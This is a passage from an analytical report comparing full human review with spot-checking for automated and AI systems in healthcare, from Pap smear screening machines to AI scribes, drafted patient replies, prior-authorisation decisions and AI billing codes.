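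This works only if the second reader finds nearly every abnormal slide that the first reader missed. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed a trial of 25,124 slides and found that routine rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the rate for first readings. That may be because second readers know a colleague has already called the slide negative, and because more than 99% of such slides are negative. In CDC's example, a second reader this inaccurate would find one or two of the five missed slides. The laboratory would then calculate a miss rate of about 6%, close to the best achievable, when the true rate was 20%.

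*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009) reports that most US laboratories claimed to catch well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. The paper describes a better way to measure this, which a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal used on 51,792 smears. A colleague looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds before the full reading, and the full reader didn't know the result. The laboratory used the abnormal slides to work out how many the quick look missed, so it could correct for those misses. If the quick look catches only half of abnormal slides, for example, the laboratory doubles the miss rate it observes for the full reader. Individual readers at McGill caught between 64% and 100% of abnormal slides.

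Rechecking a 10% sample would take a long time to identify the worst of those readers. Suppose a reader catches 64% of abnormal slides and reads 5,000 slides a year, of which 150 are abnormal. That reader would miss 54. About five of these would fall into the 10% sample, and a second reader as inaccurate as those in the trial would find one or two. In roughly one year out of four, the second reader would find none.

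Rescreening also finds few errors in practice. In *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears*, a laboratory re-examined 3,097 of 31,914 slides over nine months and found seven errors in the original reports. At that rate, a second reading of the remaining slides would have found about 65 more. The 10% rule may make readers more careful, but it corrects few errors. It is also a poor way to measure errors unless the laboratory knows what share of them the second reader catches.

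### The machine that files slides unread

AutoPap, a machine that scans smears and ranks them by how likely they are to be abnormal, was first sold in the US to recheck slides that people had read as negative. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that an FDA advisory panel rejected its use for first readings in September 1996, and that the company came back with a larger set of prospective data. The FDA approved it for first readings in May 1998. Under FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), the machine may classify up to 25% of the slides it processes as needing no further review, and must select at least 15% for a second reading by a person. Laboratories may not use it on slides from patients they consider high-risk.

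The trial reported in *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) compared two ways of handling the same slides. In the ordinary arm, cytotechnologists read every slide and rescreened a random 10% of the negatives. In the machine-assisted arm, the laboratory filed the quarter the machine ranked lowest as normal, people read the rest with the machine's score visible, and the highest-ranked slides got a second check. The machine-assisted arm found more of the abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms.

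This supports the arrangement as a whole. Some of the gain probably came from directing second readings to suspicious slides. When Renshaw and colleagues looked at rescreening alone, the machine found 80 missed cases and routine manual rescreening found 11. As in the Mayo Clinic's test, experts judged only the slides on which the two arms disagreed, so an error that both arms missed would have counted as a success.

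The best later test of the unread slides is *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a randomised trial in Greater Manchester in which staff read 48,271 samples both by eye and with machine assistance. FocalPoint, the successor to AutoPap, marked 22% of slides as needing no review. Those slides included 3.1% of the cases of serious precancer or cancer that the trial detected, compared with an expected 22% if the machine had picked slides at random. The real share could be higher, because a case that every reader missed would never have reached a biopsy.

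In this trial, machine assistance did worse on the slides that people still read than on those released without review. The machines showed readers the parts of each slide most likely to be abnormal. Readers got through 60% to 80% more slides a day, but overall, machine-assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of serious precancer or cancer than reading by eye. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells and the reader hadn't recognised them. Readers also found the work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against machine-assisted reading but called the no-review option very reliable.

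Newer systems still keep a person involved in every case. Hologic's Genius system uses AI to pick a gallery of cells from a scan that may contain 100,000. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* requires a cytotechnologist or pathologist to review the whole gallery before reaching a diagnosis. The MAVARIC readers missed cells when doing a similar task, although the Genius software is newer and its readers may do better. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* describes a model in which similar technology would cut staff time for reviewing and reporting slides by almost 70%, with experts still making the final decision.

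### What an AI agent lacks

Laboratory software stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. The Genius algorithm is locked and doesn't learn from the slides it processes. FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (2022) records that FocalPoint's manufacturer had to notify the agency that year when it changed the supplier of a single component. An AI agent built on a language model may change whenever its vendor updates the model, and it can respond differently to the same request. A hospital could insist on a fixed version and repeat its tests after each update.

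It is harder to give an agent stable inputs. A blood analyser receives one kind of material, prepared in one way, and it can reject a clotted sample. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, AutoPap couldn't process 977 of 9,665 specimens, 12 of which were abnormal. The machine set these specimens aside without classifying them, so people could read them. A language model will usually write a fluent answer even when the patient's record is incomplete or contradictory, so the hospital has to build separate checks to stop it from answering in those cases.

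Laboratory errors are also easier to confirm than errors in an agent's summaries. Staff can run a blood sample again, and a biopsy can settle a disagreement about a smear. Women have repeat smears, which give the laboratory another chance to find a slow-growing lesion. If an agent leaves an old heart problem out of a summary, two doctors may disagree about whether that was an error, and there may be no second summary to catch it. Cytology laboratories have a long history of reporting flattering figures about their accuracy, which suggests that hospitals would measure these vaguer errors even less well.

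The control sample is the laboratory check that would be hardest to reproduce for an agent that handles messages. The analyser measures the control and the patients' blood with the same chemical reaction, so a correct control reading is good evidence that every potassium result that morning is accurate. A hospital could give an agent 100 test messages with known correct answers each day, and a sudden drop in its score would be a reason to stop it. But a perfect score would be only weak evidence that the agent will handle the next real message correctly, because that message might combine a new symptom, an old drug and a missing test in a way that none of the 100 did.

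## Notes and patient messages drafted by AI

Hospitals usually require full review of clinic notes and patient replies written by AI, meaning that a clinician must approve each draft before it enters the record or reaches the patient. But clinicians can approve a draft without reading it closely. If many do, a hospital might lose little by checking only a sample.

### How the drafts are made

An AI scribe records a visit and transcribes the conversation, and a language model writes a note from the transcript. The clinician then edits and signs the note. One US health system used scribes for more than 2.5 million visits in one year (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026, *From authoring to editing*).

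When a patient messages the care team through the hospital's portal (a website or app), a language model can draft a reply from the message and sometimes parts of the patient's record. The draft appears in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician can edit and send it or write a new reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of these drafts, all from the US. The seven that tested the drafts on live messages used GPT-4, so current models may do better.

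An AI scribe can transcribe a word incorrectly, leave out something the patient said, fill a gap with a plausible but false detail, or attribute a fact to the wrong person. A model that drafts replies can make similar mistakes, and it may also lack a fact from the patient's record that would change the answer.

### Errors in notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each error. 31.3% of the notes had at least one error that the panel did not refute. The figure falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided.

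| Kind of error | What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis | Advice, but no diagnosis |
| Invention | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | An aspirin allergy |
| Wrong attribution | The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer | Cancer in the patient's mother |
| Wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
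| Plan recorded as done | A heart tracing still to be arranged | A heart tracing performed that day |

A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But in a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the judging standard was. A hospital therefore can't compare two vendors' error rates unless the same people counted the errors in the same way.

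During a two-month pilot in 2024, doctors at UC Davis Health in California rated AI-drafted notes from their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports omissions in 18% of 356 drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Most errors were minor, but 19 notes (5.3%) had an error that a doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had such an error. The true number could be higher, because doctors may have overlooked some errors.

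Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which AI notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Spot-checking would have to be judged against the notes doctors write when they are busy, which are seldom complete.

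### What scribes save

The time savings are modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Doctors assigned the Nabla scribe cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which would have diluted any effect. Doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", but the researchers relied on surveys and didn't audit the notes.

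A smaller trial in Wisconsin randomised 66 clinicians into three waves, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360 reports that the AI scribe reduced exhaustion but didn't significantly increase professional fulfilment. Average scores for note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 across the measures, but high averages can hide the occasional dangerous error that a reviewer is there to find.

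In an observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, those who adopted AI scribes spent about 13 fewer minutes in the electronic health record for every eight hours of scheduled time. The most frequent users saved twice as much, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. For a doctor who sees 16 patients in those eight hours, even the larger saving is less than two minutes a patient, so two more minutes of checking per note would cancel it. Hospitals are therefore asking doctors to review notes carefully while counting on savings that depend partly on quick review.

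### Errors in drafted replies

In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The drafts also gave patients more education and less direct instruction than doctors' replies did, which is dangerous when a patient needs to go to an emergency department immediately.

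Newer models still make mistakes. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages with drafts from two models that a hospital ran itself. Clinicians preferred the hospital's models, mostly because their drafts were more complete and empathetic. Differences in correctness were smaller, and clinicians sometimes had concerns about the clinical recommendations.

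### Whether reviewers catch the errors

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

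In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error. Yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. That is at most nine physicians per draft, but at least 13 missed the error, so at least four edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counts an edited draft as a checked draft will overestimate how often its physicians catch errors.

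The experiment was small, and it had no comparison group of physicians answering the same messages without a draft. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without one, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem was automation bias. The physicians also didn't know these patients, and their mistakes couldn't harm a real patient, so reviewers in practice might be more careful. But they might be less careful if errors are rarer in practice than in the experiment, where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

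Other experiments suggest that people do better when they have something to check the text against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several published results. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 61.8% on average, ranging from 42% to 92% individually.

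How clinicians edit AI drafts may also matter. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye specialists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The specialists wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and told the AI how to change others. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced new errors. The researchers also saw signs of automation bias, although most drafts were accurate.

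Much less is known about the notes that doctors sign. Raka and colleagues point out that studies of AI scribes in use measure time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors. A hospital could measure this without planting errors by having a second clinician compare the recording with the AI's draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits, then count how many of the draft's errors remained after signing. At UC Davis's rate, 1,000 visits would include about 53 drafts with a potentially serious error, enough to estimate roughly how often clinicians catch them.

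### Drafts that clinicians leave unchanged

At UC Davis, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. They changed no more than 9% of the words in half the notes. One doctor changed an average of 1.9%, or about six words in a 300-word note, while another changed 69.3%.

An unedited note may have needed no changes. The UC Davis doctors had no concerns about 68% of the notes they rated, so they could have had good reason to leave 15% unedited. As with overridden drug warnings, the number of clicks or edits doesn't show whether anyone was paying attention. It would be sensible to audit the doctor who changes six words per note first, but that doctor may speak clearly and see simple cases.

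There is also evidence that many clinicians read AI scribes' notes properly. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 visits and found that edits most often concerned orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), medicines (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Only 7.2% concerned language style, which would probably have been edited more often than clinical content if clinicians were just tidying the text.

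In live pilots, clinicians did not reflexively approve drafted replies. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 12% to 20% of drafts at first. At one health system, use later rose to 35.8%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports higher use at a Dutch university hospital, where staff started from the draft in 58% of messages. But only 43% of those replies used a large part of the draft's text, and response times didn't change significantly.

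Clinicians filter AI drafts by choosing which ones to use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts they used had an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they didn't use. Sending replies automatically would remove this filter, so patients would receive the worse drafts too. But the filter works best on visible flaws. Errors in the used drafts were more likely than those in the unused drafts to involve failing to escalate a problem or to tell the patient when to seek urgent help.

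### Using software to choose which notes to check

A hospital that wanted to spot-check notes could have a second AI model compare each note with the transcript and send suspicious ones to a clinician. These checkers are fairly good at finding errors in the text but bad at finding omissions, because nothing in the note points to them. When Fox and colleagues tested eight designs on pairs of notes, the checkers usually scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version, but most did little better than chance when a fact was missing.

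Results improve if the software first lists every fact in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. The researchers tested two versions of this method and an ordinary checker on notes from the three commercial scribes. The table applies their results to 1,000 notes with the mix of errors found in the audit. Of these, 154 would have an omission and 687 would have no known error. The table leaves out the other 159, which would have only other kinds of error.

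| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flags (of 154) | Notes with no known error that it flags (of 687) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checker giving an overall score | 46 | 67 |
| Separate check of each fact | 80 | 154 |
| List and check in a single prompt | 131 | 304 |

The last checker finds most of the omissions, but clinicians would have to read at least 435 notes to benefit, and some would still miss the omission. The lead author works for a company that runs AI checks on such notes, which makes these unfavorable results more credible than favorable ones would be. For now, software could help clinicians decide which notes to read first, but it isn't reliable enough to decide which notes can go unread.

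### If approval has become a reflex

The argument for spot-checking is that a signature from someone who didn't read the draft gives only false reassurance. A few reviewers with enough time, a transcript and no quota might find more errors than hundreds of hurried signers. Signers may hurry because, according to AHRQ, hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce mental effort, and clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing less carefully.

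But weak review still stops some errors. If physicians catch a third of the errors in drafted replies, as in the simulation, then ending review would let 50% more errors reach patients. Spot-checking would add few errors only if physicians reviewing every draft caught almost none, and no study has found that.

Defenders of full review also say that the signer knows the patient. For notes, this is a strong argument because the signer took part in the consultation. In one telephone consultation in Fox and colleagues' audit, the doctor said aloud that an examination wasn't possible, but the scribe still wrote an examination section describing the patient's rash. The doctor on the call could spot that mistake immediately, but a colleague would have to check the recording to find it, because the note reads like an ordinary description of a rash.

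The argument is weaker for messages, because the person who answers may be a nurse or a covering doctor who has never met the patient. But local knowledge still matters. The eye specialists most often edited generic answers to fit their hospital's practices and their patients' expectations, which an outside reviewer might not know.

The signer is also responsible for the text and may be liable if it harms someone, which is a reason to read carefully that the physicians in the simulation didn't have. But liability doesn't give a doctor with 40 unread messages more time. The hospital can also benefit from leaving the responsibility with the signer while setting a workload that makes careful reading impossible.

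For notes, the better compromise is probably to narrow what the signer must check. The largest group of errors in the audit concerned allergies and medicines, so the software could ask the doctor to confirm those, along with the diagnosis and any orders, before signing. The hospital could then spot-check the rest of the note. The confirmation step would need testing, because doctors might learn to click through it as they do with drug warnings.

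### Four kinds of message

Messages vary more than notes do, so one rule for all of them makes little sense. The simplest concern appointment logistics, such as where to park or whether to fast before a scan. In a study of questions about vein disease that Hu and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 answered all 20 administrative questions appropriately and completely, but only 75% of 20 complex medical ones. With only 20 administrative questions tested, the true error rate on them could still be about 14%. But replies about logistics are good candidates for spot-checking, because software can check many of them against the clinic's calendar and instructions, and a wrong one usually wastes the patient's time rather than harming their health.

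The greater risk is misclassifying a message as purely administrative. A patient might write, "Can I move Thursday's appointment? My calf is still swollen and it hurts to drive." An AI that answers only the scheduling question may miss a blood clot. Any message that mentions a symptom should go to a clinician, and staff should regularly read a random sample of the messages that the software classed as administrative.

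Replies about normal results could also move to spot-checking, unless a doctor ordered the test to investigate a symptom. The laboratory has already decided that the result is reliable, and clinicians can approve the wording for each test in advance, so the AI only has to choose the right text. But a normal mammogram doesn't explain a lump that the patient can feel, and a cheerful automatic reply could persuade her to stop asking about it. The doctor who ordered the test should write or approve the reply in these cases.

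Messages about symptoms need full review before release. Two of the four errors in the simulation were failures to recognise an emergency, and only five of the 20 physicians noticed that the reply about the child was wrong. A check the next morning could come too late for a patient who has been told to rest at home. Hospitals could also try hiding the draft until the clinician has read the patient's message and rated its urgency. This would take a few seconds and let the clinician form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

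Medication advice should also stay under full review, except perhaps for replies that only repeat the directions on the current prescription. If a patient asks how often to take a tablet, software can copy those directions and confirm that they match, so staff could check a sample of these replies. But the prescription doesn't show whether a patient who has been vomiting since yesterday should keep taking the tablets, so staff should review any reply to that question.

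## Insurance approvals, coding and billing

Once a doctor signs a clinic note, the hospital also uses it to get paid. Staff send parts of it to the insurer to show that a treatment is necessary, and coders turn it into the codes on the bill. Most errors in this paperwork are less dangerous than a wrong dose, but some keep patients from getting treatment.

### From clinic note to payment

Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient with back pain an epidural steroid injection, which delivers an anti-inflammatory drug close to the spinal nerves. Many US insurers require **prior authorisation**, meaning the insurer must agree to cover a treatment before the patient has it. Hospital staff look up the insurer's conditions, collect the notes and scans that show the patient meets them, and send a request. The insurer approves it, refuses it or asks for more information.

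After the injection, a coder assigns one code for the diagnosis and another for the procedure, and these codes largely determine the payment. If the insurer refuses at either stage, staff can appeal with a letter and more records.

Hospitals can now buy AI for all three tasks. Humata Health sells software that prepares authorisation requests, Fathom and CodaMetrix sell software that codes some visits without human involvement, and Epic's billing assistant, Penny, suggests codes and drafts appeal letters. Insurers and their contractors use similar tools to judge authorisation requests. Genzeon, for example, has simple bots for intake and AI agents that summarise patients' records and compare them with clinical guidelines, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*.

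Hospitals' and insurers' software often can't communicate directly. Federal rules will require many insurers to accept electronic approval requests straight from hospitals' record systems from January 1, 2027, but *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reports that most are still struggling to connect their systems.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

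| Error | Immediate effect | What a later check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval | The insurer pays for unnecessary care | Often recover the money |
| Wrong refusal | The patient waits, pays or goes without | Approve the care, but not undo the delay |
| Code too high | The insurer pays too much | Return the money, if someone notices |
| Code too low | The hospital loses income | Send a corrected bill, within a deadline |

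A wrong approval can harm the patient as well as waste money, because an unnecessary procedure can cause pain, bleeding or infection. But the patient's own doctor has at least recommended the procedure. After a wrong refusal, the patient may not get care that the doctor considers necessary.

The office of Sen. Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, describes a former mail carrier with scoliosis whose injection was refused on March 4, 2026. His back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. He tried to pay for the injection himself, but was turned down while his provider appealed. The injection was approved on March 30, more than seven weeks after the original request. An audit that found the mistake in April would have come too late to shorten his wait.

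Insurers refuse a sizeable minority of requests. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives these figures for ordinary, non-urgent requests:

| Type of insurance | Requests refused | Refusals overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans for people on Medicare, mostly aged 65 and over) | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
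| Plans sold on the federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Successful appeals don't show that two-thirds of Medicare Advantage refusals are mistakes, because patients and doctors rarely appeal and probably choose the cases they expect to win. Many successful appeals also depend on new paperwork. Home Health Line reports that in a Medicare program for home health care, first-level appeals overturned 51.6% of denied claims in 2024, most commonly because the agency sent documents it had left out before. In those cases the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly. A hospital could prevent some of these refusals by having software check that each request is complete, which is much easier than judging whether the treatment is necessary.

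### Disputes over automated refusals

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and that the patients had already received their care. Still, a doctor was formally responsible for every refusal, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's record.

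Later that year, families sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off older patients' care in nursing homes. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and doesn't decide coverage. Digital Health Insights cites a 2024 report that Medicare Advantage plans refused more requests after adopting AI. That rise doesn't show that the extra refusals were wrong, but federal inspectors have since found that when these plans refused care after a hospital stay, 95% of appeals succeeded. A letter from the office of Rep. DelBene (2026) quotes this figure but wrongly presents it as a share of all refusals.

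Several states now require a clinician to make the decision to refuse. California has required this since January 2025 for refusals on medical grounds. Texas bars automated systems from making refusals, and an Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each one individually and use independent judgment. Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the 1.2-second review, although a regulator would need data on review times to enforce it. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, so many patients lack these protections.

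These laws leave insurers free to automate approvals. That makes sense, because an insurer that approves too much bears most of the cost itself.

### Medicare's pilot

Medicare is testing the same division on a large scale. Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to the private plans, has seldom required permission in advance. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model) has required it for more than a dozen kinds of procedure in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can still go ahead without asking, but a contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

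The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) hired one technology company per state. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants automatic approvals "wherever possible" but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal.

Early figures from Texas show how much physician review can matter. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and the figure rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. At those rates, if the first answer had been final, 380 of every 1,000 requests would have been refused, including about 220 that a physician would have approved. Some requesting doctors may have supplied missing records before the physician review, so the first answers weren't necessarily mistakes given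 the information available at the time.

In the latest results, which cover the pilot's first six months, patients in the six states had 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted procedures (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of untargeted services didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The counts included people not on Medicare, so the drop among patients subject to the pilot was probably larger.

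The study doesn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also doesn't compare AI with human reviewers, because the states introduced prior authorisation and AI at the same time. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Doctors may have learned what to send, but the contractors also had large backlogs at first, and the study counts a patient still waiting for an injection the same as one who never needed it.

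*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters from CMS to two contractors. CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The limit was three days. It told the Washington contractor, Virtix Health, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for them, mention one request that went unanswered for 83 days. They also show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved.

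Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Doctors there still complained in March of waits of more than a month, so at least some of the delay seems to have come from missing portals and tracking numbers rather than medical judgment. A hospital that automates decisions but doesn't change the paperwork around them could have the same problem.

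The pilot was still running in early December 2026. The stopgap law that funds it expires on December 11, and a House committee has approved a ban on funding it.

### Paying reviewers for refusals

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a contractor earns a share of the money Medicare saves when the contractor refuses a request, and nothing when it approves one. If Medicare would normally pay $1,000 for a procedure and used to deny 10% of such claims, the contractor receives 25% of the remaining $900, or $225, for a refusal.

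CMS reduces the payment for poor quality, including inaccurate decisions, but even the worst possible score cuts it by only 10%, or $22.50 in this example. Other safeguards are stronger. The contractor isn't paid if it approves a resubmitted request within 120 days or if the patient wins an appeal. It must also process unlimited resubmissions at its own cost, and CMS can expel it for making too many mistakes. Apart from CMS's own audits, these safeguards all depend on someone challenging the refusal, so a wrong refusal is still profitable when the patient or doctor gives up.

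By contrast, the contractors that ordinarily process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. They therefore have no financial stake in the outcome. A clinician who checks refusals for a company that profits from them is in a similar position to the physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals in Utah, except that the clinician is under pressure to refuse.

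### Spot-checking trusted doctors

WISeR also includes a form of spot-checking called a "gold card". A doctor or clinic that has made at least 10 requests and had at least 90% of them approved can be exempt from review for a year. During that year, the contractor may ask for records for no more than 10 claims. In Texas, the contractor's software automatically approves these doctors' requests and claims, as West (2026) reported in *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6*.

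Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program* (2026) sets an easier threshold of 80% in Washington State, rising to 90% in January 2027. By late September, more than 60 clinicians there had qualified. Virtix counts only the last version of each request, so a doctor whose requests all fail at first but succeed on the second try still has a perfect record. That seems fair, since the aim is to find doctors whose patients qualify for treatment rather than those with the best paperwork.

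But ten claims are too few to identify a careless doctor reliably. If passing required at least nine of the ten claims to follow the rules, a doctor who breaks them in one claim out of five would still pass 38% of the time, and a doctor who breaks them in only one out of 20 would fail 9% of the time. The exemption also covers every procedure in the pilot, so a doctor can earn it with ten requests for injections and then implant nerve stimulators without review. Counting each kind of procedure separately would be safer, as with Utah's 192 drugs.

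A doctor who falls below the gold card's threshold may lose the exemption, but only after 60 days' notice. The Utah agreement for Doctronic had no provision for withdrawal.

### How accurate AI coding is

Published figures on AI coding go out of date quickly. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush and colleagues gave language models the official description of a code and asked for the code itself. GPT-4, the best of them, was exactly right for 34% of current US diagnosis codes and 50% of procedure codes. That result is a poor guide to the products hospitals use now, because models have improved greatly since then and coding software can look codes up instead of recalling them from memory. The study also did not test the harder task of choosing which diagnoses in a long record belong on the bill. Vendors more often advertise the share of visits their software codes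 without human help than the share it codes correctly.

Human coders also make mistakes. *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Burns and colleagues, 2012) found a median accuracy of 83% across British studies. When an AI disagrees with a human coder, the AI may therefore be right. For a fair test, a senior coder has to work from the record without seeing either answer.

Even a fair accuracy figure doesn't show which way the errors go. A tired coder who picks the wrong level for a visit may go too high or too low, but software that misapplies a rule makes the same mistake every time the rule applies. In US outpatient billing, for instance, coders are not allowed to record a suspected illness as a confirmed one. A model that coded "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia would do so for every such patient, and each bill would look reasonable to anyone who didn't read the note closely.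 Errors in the notes add to this risk. The false diabetes diagnosis in one of UC Davis's AI-drafted notes could have become a billing code if the doctor had missed it.

Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a hospital that knowingly overbills Medicare can owe three times the loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a hospital can be liable without intending to cheat. An honest mistake isn't fraud, but a hospital would struggle to claim it made one if it saw its average bill jump after installing coding software and chose not to investigate. Hospitals must also return any overpayment they find, normally within 60 days.

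### Audits by sample

Billing is already mostly spot-checked. According to GAO, Medicare's contractors review only a small percentage of claims before paying them. To estimate how much it pays in error, traditional Medicare has reviewers compare a random sample of claims with patients' records each year. The sample contains tens of thousands of claims out of more than a billion. In 2024, an estimated 7.66% of spending, or $31.7 billion, was paid in error. Most of that was for claims with missing or inadequate documentation, so the figure isn't an estimate of fraud.

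Auditors can also use a sample to estimate how much a hospital owes. In **extrapolation**, they review a random set of its claims and multiply the average overpayment by the total number of claims. To allow for sampling error, Medicare's contractors usually demand the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate itself. They may extrapolate only if the error rate is high or persistent, or if the hospital failed to improve after training. A hospital can do the same calculation on its own bills without meeting these conditions.

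Suppose a hospital bills Medicare for 40,000 clinic visits a year, and coding a visit one level too high or too low changes the payment by $40. Both numbers are invented, but a $40 difference is realistic.

| | Human coders | AI coder |
|---|---|---|
| Visits coded correctly | 92% | 95% |
| Visits coded too high | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Visits coded too low | 1,600 | 0 |
| Overbilled | $64,000 | $80,000 |
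| Underbilled | $64,000 | $0 |

The AI is more accurate than the coders, but it is worse for Medicare and riskier for the hospital. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify replacing the coders and ending the checks.

A random sample of 400 AI-coded visits would contain about 20 errors, all of them too high. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all 20 being too high would be about one in a million, so even this small sample would be convincing evidence that the software is biased. The errors would total $800, or an average of $2 per sampled visit, which gives an estimated overpayment of $80,000 across 40,000 visits. Medicare's contractors normally use the lower limit of the estimate, which would be about $58,000.

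If a court found that the hospital had acted recklessly, the hospital would owe $240,000 in triple damages, plus penalties. At the 2025 minimum of just over $14,000 a claim, the penalties for 2,000 claims would exceed $28 million, although settlements usually come to far less. A coder who spent ten minutes on each visit would need about 67 hours to check the sample and more than three years of full-time work to check every visit.

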